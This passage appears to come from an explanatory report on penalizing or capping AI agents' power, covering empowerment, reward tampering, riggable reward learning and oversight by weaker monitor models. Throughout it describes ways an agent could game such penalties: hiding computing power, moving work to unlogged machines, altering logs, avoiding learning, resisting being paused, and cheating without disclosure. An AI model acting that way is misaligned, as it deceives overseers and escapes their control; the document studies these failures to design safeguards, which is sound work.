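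An agent can also lower the penalty without any false estimate. In one test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. Some versions of the penalty compared the world with how it would look if the agent had never acted. Under those versions, the agent saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break, which ended the penalty. Turner and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment.

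### Empowerment

Another measure, empowerment, asks how much an agent could influence what it later observes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as

E = max I(A; S)

where A is the agent's action and S is what its sensors register afterward. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the number of bits that one reveals about the other on average. The maximum covers every possible way of choosing actions, so empowerment measures potential influence, not what the agent actually does. Engineers call the same quantity the capacity of a communication channel.

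In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. An agent that can reach eight states has 3 bits of empowerment. If it finds a key to a room with eight more states, it has 4 bits.

Researchers usually reward empowerment, but a designer could penalize it instead. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and concluded that it would not quite work. An agent with a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes gets only one bit of empowerment from it, because the agent can only press it or not. If someone writes down everything the agent does, the agent's empowerment reaches the maximum even if it has little effect on anything else. A penalty might also lead an agent to destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

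The designer can choose which parts of the future to count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the world where control matters. The designer could count control over servers and ignore control over the agent's own position, but the agent would not be penalized for controlling anything the sensor leaves out.

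An agent computes its empowerment using a model of what its actions would lead to, so the result is what Salge and his coauthors call "the agent's approximation of its own empowerment". An agent that has not discovered what a key opens will report 3 bits instead of 4. If its designer penalizes empowerment, the agent scores higher by not trying the key.

### Where the figure comes from

A power penalty could also use other quantities, such as money or computing time. How an agent can influence the figure depends on where the figure comes from.

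| Source of the figure | Examples | How the agent can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own statement | A report of the accounts it controls | By stating something else |
| A calculation from the agent's learned estimates | Q-values, empowerment | By what it explores and learns, or by choosing actions whose effects it underestimates |
| A record that someone else keeps | Bank balances, computing logs, lists of permissions | By changing what it holds, moving it elsewhere or altering the record |

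An outside record is the hardest to falsify, but the agent's actions still affect it. This is partly intended, because the penalty should fall when the agent gives up a permission. But the penalty will also fall if the agent moves its work to a machine that the record does not cover, or persuades a person to keep a password for it.

### Drawing the incentive to tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams to show when an agent could gain by interfering with its reward. Squares stand for decisions, circles for facts about the world, diamonds for rewards, and solid arrows for causal links. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to the reward.

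One of their diagrams shows a reward that depends on a sensor's reading. The agent's action can affect the reading, and so the reward, either by changing the state of the world or by changing how the sensor works. In their example, an agent earns points for collecting diamonds, and it can raise its score by sticking pictures of diamonds to its own camera.

A power penalty lowers an agent's score based on how much computing power a log records it as holding. The designer wants the agent to improve its score by holding less. If the agent can change how the log records its holdings, it can also improve its score by making the log show less than it holds.

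Such a diagram can rule out an incentive, but it can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. The diagram also doesn't cover every way of avoiding a penalty. For example, an agent can move its work to an unlogged machine and leave the log accurate. Everitt and colleagues treat exploiting a badly designed rule as a separate problem.

### When the agent can influence the rule

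A designer may not know in advance what should count as power. The agent might have to learn this by asking people, whose answers it could influence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as the goal. Becoming a banker is worth 10 points and becoming a doctor is worth 1.

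If the child knows that the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this way of learning riggable. A learning process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions the learner might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, is the same whatever the learner does. The child's learning would be unriggable if each parent were equally likely to give either answer.

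But if the parents happen to disagree, the choice of whom to ask still determines the child's goal. The stricter condition is that the learning process should be uninfluenceable, meaning that facts about the world settle the right goal and the learner's actions only reveal it. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is everything the learner has done and observed, and the sum covers every possible world μ. The child's learning meets this condition if the parents always agree.

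Armstrong and colleagues also simulated an agent that knew both parents would say doctor. It never asked them, so it counted both goals as equally likely. It went straight for the banker's money and gave itself 4.9 points, although its score under the correct goal was −0.1. An AI agent under a power cap could do the same if it were penalized only after learning that a borrowed server counts toward the cap, because it would score higher by not asking.

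An agent must be able to influence the measurement of its power, because the measurement has to fall when the agent gives something up. The penalty rule can still be uninfluenceable if nothing the agent does affects what counts as power, how heavily each unit is penalized or who measures it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest telling an agent to follow the instructions that people would have written if they had never turned it on. The agent could still pressure people into writing different instructions, but it would gain nothing by doing so.

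The drawback is that people could no longer easily change the rule. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable. Yet regulators often have to change a rule after someone finds a way around it, as they did with banks' conduits.

### Hiding 40 units

Suppose an agent may hold 100 units of computing power and actually holds 140. Its score falls by 1 point for each unit it reports above the cap. Someone checks the report with probability p, and a false report costs K points if the check exposes it. An agent that reports 140 loses 40 points. One that reports 100 loses pK points on average, so hiding the excess pays when

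40 > pK

To prevent this, K must be at least 400 if p is 0.1 and at least 4,000 if p is 0.01. This is Becker's condition with the penalty for honesty in place of the gain from a breach.

A fixed penalty K deters false reports only when the breach is small. If K is 500 and p is 0.1, a false report loses an agent 50 points on average. An agent that holds 140 units would lose 40 points by reporting them, so it is honest. An agent that holds 200 would lose 100, so it hides the excess, and hiding further units doesn't raise its expected penalty. The designer can prevent this by penalizing each hidden unit, by at least 10 points when p is 0.1.

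The agent may also use the extra units to avoid detection. Suppose K is 500 and the 40 extra units let the agent alter enough logs to cut p from 0.1 to 0.05. The expected penalty for a false report falls from 50 to 25 points, which makes hiding worthwhile. As with human offenders, the designer would have had to base K on the lower probability of detection after the breach.

### Why a training penalty is not a fine

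The calculation assumes an agent that weighs consequences before it acts. Turner's planning agents do this, and K can be any number for them. The designer subtracts points and doesn't have to collect anything, so the judgment-proof problem does not arise.

Most large AI systems learn differently. A training algorithm scores what the system did and adjusts it so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. The system learns only from checks that took place. If it makes a false report in 100 training runs and each run has a 1 percent chance of being checked, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody checks any of them. Training would then reward every false report, however large K was. Even when a check exposes a false report, the system may learn to evade checks instead of reporting truthfully, as OpenAI's coding model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

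Once the developer has released the system and stopped training it, a lower score no longer changes anything. Unlike a company or an official, the system also has no savings, career or reputation to lose. A regulator could fine the developer instead, which resembles Shavell's remedy of extending liability to a parent company. But the developer would still have to find a way to change the system.

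The operator can shut an agent down or cancel its passwords. These measures stop the breach even if the agent doesn't respond to incentives, so they depend less on K than on noticing the breach in time.

### Which lessons from human caps carry over

**Separate records.** A company that rents out computing power could report on an agent as Danish employers report on taxpayers, since it needs accurate records for its own bills. Hugging Face's records helped to identify OpenAI's agents in much the same way. But an agent that can break into other companies' computers may be able to change their logs, while few taxpayers can change their employer's payroll. Everitt and colleagues expect that a sufficiently capable agent could get around most attempts to isolate or encrypt its reward. Separate records may therefore work least well for the most powerful systems.

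**Random backchecks.** A developer can recheck a random sample of agents' logs, as the engineers in Gujarat did with auditors' readings. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) made leading language models the administrators of a simulated computer system and looked for signs of power-seeking, such as acquiring resources they didn't need. After the researchers used human-labeled examples to correct for measurement errors, the rates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 percent per model. But a model might detect a simulation, as Volkswagen's cars detected a laboratory test, so developers would also need to check agents' ordinary work.

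In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replaced the agent's own Q-values with scores from other AI models, which the agent didn't choose. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each of 300 programming problems, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, they secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored the solutions without knowing what to look for. The penalty was the total difference between their scores for a solution and their scores for the least thorough one, which never contained a planted flaw.

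| Method | Share of chosen solutions with a planted flaw | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the most thorough solution | 55 percent | 29 percent |
| Penalty, with a target of 10 percent flawed | 9.7 percent | 15.3 percent |
| Penalty, with a target of 5 percent flawed | 5 percent | 14.3 percent |
| Always choose the least thorough solution | 0 percent | 12 percent |

The weaker models limited a stronger one, but meeting the 5 percent target halved the number of problems solved. The result was only slightly better than always choosing the least thorough solution.

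**Automatic sanctions.** Like the size limit on Wells Fargo, Overman and Bayati's penalty doesn't depend on a new vote. The weight λ rises after each flawed solution and falls after each sound one, by the rule

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

where the loss is 1 for a flawed solution and 0 for a sound one, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The researchers proved that the average loss can't stay above the target in the long run, even if the problems are chosen to cause trouble.

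This guarantee depends on someone identifying the flawed solutions. The researchers knew which they were because they had planted the flaws. If reviewers missed half of them at random, λ would settle where reviewers found flaws in 5 percent of solutions, and the true rate would be 10 percent. Overman and Bayati also warn that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since λ rises only after a loss. An automatic limit that doesn't wait for a loss, such as a permission that expires unless a person renews it, would be safer in those cases.

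A count of an agent's permissions is harder to distort than the agent's own estimate of its empowerment, just as total assets were harder for banks to understate than risk-weighted assets. But a simple count treats the password to a test folder and the password to a power grid as equal. A designer could combine the two methods by letting the agent estimate its power but never letting the penalty fall below what a simple count would give, similar to the Basel Committee's output floor.

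### Recent measures of power

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured empowerment by training a separate program on records of what an agent observed and did, so the agent did not have to estimate anything. In simple games where they could also calculate empowerment directly, the estimates and the calculated values had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would mean that both put every situation in the same order.

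Song and colleagues averaged over the actions the agent took, not all those it could have taken. This suited their purpose of evaluating agents' abilities, but a cap based on that average would miss an agent that had acquired a password and not yet used it. The estimate also depends on accurate records, and OpenAI's agents altered some of theirs.

Other researchers measure human power rather than the AI system's. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that an AI system should try to increase human power and distribute it fairly. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates a person's empowerment over all the ways they could respond to events, including ones they would not choose.

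Such an objective would penalize an AI system for gaining power at people's expense, but the system could still influence the measurement. The 2025 proposal and a successor, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), both list manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused among the possible side effects. An assistant that makes people more capable has a reason to resist being switched off, because that would lower their measured power. A direct cap on the system's own power would discourage this resistance.

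### When a rough self-estimate may be enough

A self-estimate might still be good enough if the system gains nothing by distorting it. In Turner's experiments, the agent learned each Q-value by predicting the reward under an auxiliary goal, and a wrong prediction did not improve its prediction score. The estimates did not have to be very good either, since random auxiliary goals worked. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which leaves room for some error.

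Everitt and colleagues describe designs that remove the incentive to tamper. In one, the agent judges its plans by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing the function later. In another, the reward depends on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of a sensor's reading. An agent that sticks pictures of diamonds to its camera knows that they are pictures, so its belief about the number of diamonds stays the same. In this respect, the agent's own estimate is better than an outside log, which the agent could alter without changing its beliefs.

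These designs assume that the agent does not plan around future changes to its beliefs or reward function, and that its beliefs and reward function affect the world only through its actions. The designer must also be able to tell from the agent's beliefs how much power it has. Everitt and colleagues left to future experiments the question of whether training can produce beliefs clear enough for this.

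An agent with no incentive to distort its estimates may still exceed a cap, because it chooses among many plans. Suppose ten plans would each add 40 units of power, and the agent's estimates are wrong by up to 10 units in either direction, at random. If the plans are otherwise equal, the agent will choose the one with the lowest estimate, which will be about 32 on average. This is the winner's curse that may have affected the German banks. The designer could use backchecks to measure such errors and then lower the cap to allow for them.
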